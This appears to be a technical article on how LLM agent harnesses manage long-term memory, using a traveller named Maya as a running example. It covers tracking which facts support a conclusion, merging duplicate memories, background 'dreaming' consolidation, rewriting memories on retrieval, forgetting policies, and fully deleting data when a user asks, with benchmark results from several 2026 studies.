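Many of the conclusions it finds will still be right. Suppose the store also holds "Maya needs no visa for Spain", which the assistant derived from her home in France and her French passport. Either fact alone was enough, so the conclusion is still right after she moves. In the supply-chain test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

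The harness can therefore record fewer links without missing errors, as long as it keeps a certificate, which is a set of source facts that guarantees the conclusion by itself. Maya's passport is a certificate for the visa conclusion. If the harness records only the link between the two, it won't rework the conclusion when she moves, but it will if she loses her French citizenship. It then has to reconsider all the relevant facts, including her address.

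One shortcut is to record a fact as support for a conclusion only if the conclusion would fail without it. For the visa conclusion this records nothing, because either fact alone supports it, so the harness would not flag the conclusion if both facts later changed. In the test, this rule found about 84% of the wrong conclusions. A model that picked out the memories supporting each conclusion found 98% to 100%, although it recorded only about half of the full ancestry in the longest chains. A random choice of the same number of links found about two-thirds.

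When the model chose the links, the agent redid 6.0 conclusions per run instead of 10.8, with almost no loss of accuracy. But choosing the links used about 100,000 tokens per run with one model and saved fewer than 3,000 tokens of rework. On the lookup questions, little of the rework was unnecessary, since at least 94% of the affected answers did change. An assistant like Maya's would do better to record everything the model used and accept some unnecessary rework. It would also have to discover errors itself, whereas the software in these tests corrected them on a schedule.

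### Merging duplicates

If Maya asks for a window seat on ten trips, ten near-identical memories can crowd other memories out of the search results. The usual remedy is to merge memories whose embeddings are similar enough. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes a harness that stores people, places and other entities as a graph. It treats two entries as the same if they have the same type and title or, failing that, if their cosine similarity is above 0.92.

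Both checks can merge memories that should stay separate. Maya might have a sister and a colleague called Marie, and the title check would treat them as one person. "Maya likes overnight trains" and "Maya dislikes overnight trains" differ by three letters and may well have a similarity above 0.92. Raising the threshold leaves more true duplicates in place and still doesn't guarantee that memories differing by one word or digit will stay separate. A harness should at least compare names, numbers and negations before merging, and keep links to the original messages so that it can undo a mistake.

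*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, May 2026) describes a Microsoft system that removes near-duplicates and forgets low-scoring memories. Its similarity threshold is only 0.559, partly because it uses a different embedding model. The team used 88 messages from eight sample chats to set the threshold so that the most similar 1% of message pairs would count as near-duplicates. This rule would label about 38 pairs in the sample as near-duplicates even if no two messages repeated each other.

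The first test used 120,000 events, such as comments and label changes, from 13,127 issues reported for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. It measured retention precision, the share of retained events that later activity referred to. The system scored 97.2%, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything, and its store was 58% smaller.

Precision doesn't count useful events that the system discarded. If 75 of every 100 events were useful and the system kept 42, of which 41 were useful, then it discarded 34 useful events. Some of them were duplicates whose information survives elsewhere, but the test can't show how many.

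The second test was question answering, so it did penalise lost information. It used the longer version of LongMemEval, with 475 sessions of history per question, and GPT-4o as the reader.

| What the system kept | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything (raw retrieval) | 71.2% |
| Up to 200,000 tokens | 70.1% |
| Up to 115,000 tokens | 65.6% |
| Up to 50,000 tokens | 49.2% |
| Up to 25,000 tokens | 38.8% |

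The gap between the first two rows is within the noise, although the reader received 35 memories from the Microsoft system and only 10 from raw retrieval. Kerestecioglu and colleagues reasonably point out that these chats contain little repetition, so a system built to remove repeats could offer little benefit.

Their results on the shorter version show more clearly that merging memories into summaries can lower accuracy. Removing near-duplicates gave 76.8% accuracy, close to the 78.4% for raw retrieval, but grouping similar memories and summarising each group gave 48.4%. On questions about something the assistant had told the user, summarising cut accuracy from 94.6% to 39.3%. The team concludes that a system should remove duplicates and not summarise.

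### Offline reorganisation, or "dreaming"

Many systems call a model after every message to extract and merge memories, which uses many tokens. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) waits until the topic changes or the passage gets too long, then processes the whole passage at once. It used 86% fewer tokens than A-Mem, an earlier system, to build the memory store for the LoCoMo benchmark. Each memory keeps a link to the original dialogue. *MEMOIR* saves a memory in about 7 milliseconds without calling a model, and merges memories later in a background job.

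Anthropic calls its version of the background job dreaming. The company launched it as a research preview on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it notices across sessions. It writes the result to a separate store and never changes the old one. The developer can inspect the new store, then use or delete it. A run usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

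For Maya's assistant, a dream could drop the Lyon fact and the airport preference that came from it. With the transcript of her January conversation, it could also recover the end date of her contract, which the original note left out, but December's transcripts alone would not be enough. The developer can steer the dream with general instructions, such as "focus on travel preferences", but an instruction to change a specific sentence usually has no effect.

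According to 杨, dreaming also chooses which memories to load at the start of every session. The selection has to stay short because too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following instructions.

There is little published evidence of how much dreaming helps. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Anthropic's other evidence, the corrected Pokémon note and the company wiki, is also thin, and Kumar found no benefit from such reorganisation. Dreaming leaves the old store intact, though, so a developer can run the same tasks with both stores and compare the results.

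### Rewriting a memory when a search returns it

Some systems instead update a memory when they retrieve it. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experiments suggest that recalling a memory makes it changeable for a while, a process called reconsolidation. In the Microsoft system, a memory can be changed for 60 minutes after it is retrieved. If a search returns the Lyon fact and Maya mentions Porto within the hour, the harness blends the new information into the old memory.

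Rewriting produced no measurable gain. On the shorter LongMemEval, the system scored 75.8% with rewriting and 76.8% without it. Kerestecioglu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of contradictions between sessions in the benchmark. But 78 of its questions concern facts that changed, and the system answered 63 of those correctly with rewriting and 65 without it.

REALM, the system that Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, describe, takes a less risky approach. It leaves the text of memories alone and changes only the links between them. After each answer, a model looks at the memories the search returned and can add, strengthen or weaken a link between any two:

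```
strengthen: new weight = weight + confidence × (1 − weight)
weaken:     new weight = weight − confidence × (weight − minimum)
```

If a link has a weight of 0.5 and the model's confidence that the link helped is 60%, the weight rises to 0.8. Each update moves the weight only part of the remaining distance to a limit, so the weight stays within its limits.

With GPT-4o-mini, REALM answered 76.0% of LoCoMo questions correctly, 7.2 points more than the best competitor. On LongMemEval it led by 1.3 points overall but scored 36.7% on questions about preferences, where another system, MAGMA, scored 73.3%. Song and colleagues report that updating the links consistently helped, but these leads reflect the whole system, including its own methods of building and searching the graph.

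Rewriting a memory when it is retrieved corrects it immediately, without waiting for the next dream. But this method misses memories that no search returns, and it draws on only one conversation, whereas a dream can compare many. Repeated rewriting also loses detail. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving Maya's exact departure time, the chance that it survives 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A harness that rewrites text in place should therefore keep the original.

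### Forgetting by age, use and usefulness

The simplest way to limit a store is to delete the oldest memories or give each one an expiry date. Sample code from Microsoft (2026) sets the default expiry at 30 days, which would be too short for someone who travels once a month. Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested which features separate substantial messages from filler in invented chats. Recency did barely better than guessing, and message length did much better. Age is more informative about whether a message is still true, which the test didn't cover.

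Forgetting by use keeps the memories that searches return most often or most recently. As with recency in ranking, this can favour an outdated fact that searches keep returning. Rusu and colleagues combine use with age and with the number of links a memory has:

```
score = 0.35 × recency of use + 0.25 × frequency of use
        + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × newness
```

A memory's recency halves every 90 days after its last use, and its newness halves every 1,000 messages after the harness creates it. The harness deletes any memory that scores below 0.10. These settings are cautious because newness alone protects a memory for its first 1,000 messages, and recency alone protects it for about 160 days after each use.

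Even so, the rule could delete something important. Suppose the assistant created the memory "Maya is allergic to nuts" 3,000 messages ago and last used it 270 days ago. Recency contributes 0.35 / 8 = 0.044 and newness 0.20 / 8 = 0.025, for a total of 0.069. If the memory also has few uses and few links, its score could fall below the threshold. A developer can prevent this by exempting memories about allergies, passports and similar matters from the rule.

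The rule removed 9.8% of the entries when applied once to a graph of 27,021. Word overlap with the correct answers didn't change, and the share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, which could be noise. Rusu and colleagues didn't try deleting 9.8% of entries at random, so it isn't clear how much the scoring helped preserve answer quality.

A third option is to keep the memories that have helped with past tasks. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compares this with simpler rules on ALFWorld, using GPT-5-mini. Its method, TraceRetain, holds 50 past episodes. When it is full, it scores each episode on features such as whether the task succeeded, how old the episode is, how much it repeats others, and how tasks went after a search returned it, then deletes the lowest-scoring one. One version uses fixed weights for these features,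 and another tunes the weights on 20 tasks.

| Rule | 100 ordinary tasks | 100 tasks with added noise | 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 88 | 39 |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 47 |
| Delete the oldest | 96 | 94 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 97.5 | 96 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, tuned weights | 96 | 97 | 49 |

The first column averages two runs. On ordinary tasks, having a memory helped a lot, but the choice of rule made no clear difference. In one run, deleting episodes at random did as well as TraceRetain with fixed weights.

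For the noisy test, Reddy followed each real episode with three fake failures on the same task, with the same embedding. The deletion rule then strongly affected what searches returned. When the harness deleted the oldest episodes, the share of relevant successes in the top five fell from 15.8% to 3.8%, because only about 12 of the 50 stored episodes were real. With tuned TraceRetain, it fell only from 16.9% to 16.6%. Success rates still differed by only three tasks in 100, which could be due to chance.

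Reddy acknowledges that the noise also favoured TraceRetain, because every fake episode was a failure and TraceRetain penalises failures. Real stores can also be noisy. The medical agent that Xiong and colleagues tested failed most of its tasks and got worse when it stored everything. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, completed 86% of the ordinary tasks without memory, so it produced few bad records. A developer whose agent rarely fails can skip the scoring and delete the oldest episodes.

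### Deletion at the user's request

When a harness forgets memories in order to save space, it can keep a shortened copy. The Microsoft design, for example, reduces a fading memory to a summary, then to its gist, and finally to a marker that something was once there. Neither the summary nor the gist would satisfy a user who has asked for the information to be deleted.

Suppose Maya once told the assistant about a knee operation and now writes, "Forget about my operation." Marking the fact invalid isn't enough, because the text stays in the store. The harness also has to find the original transcript, any summary of that conversation, and conclusions such as "Maya needs stations with lifts".

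The certificates that work for corrections are not enough for deletion. If Maya also travels with a heavy suitcase, the suitcase alone justifies the conclusion about lifts, so the harness may never have recorded the link to her operation. The conclusion might read "Maya needs lifts because of her knee and her suitcase", which would still be partly true after the deletion and would still reveal the operation. Deletion therefore requires a record of each memory's full ancestry, including sources the conclusion didn't need.

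Deleted information can also remain in old versions of a memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a permanent earlier version, which helps developers undo mistakes. If the assistant edits out the sentence about Maya's knee, the sentence stays in the history. According to i-SCOOP, permanently deleting a store removes its memories and their versions, while archiving it just makes it read-only.

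Microsoft lets users tell an agent directly to forget something, but the command can remove only the copies that the system finds. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents that found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on deleting it.

A dream leaves its input store intact, and Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the developer deletes them. If the harness deletes the record of Maya's operation from the current store but not from a transcript, the next dream may write it back. The harness should therefore delete the transcript and the older stores before it runs another dream.
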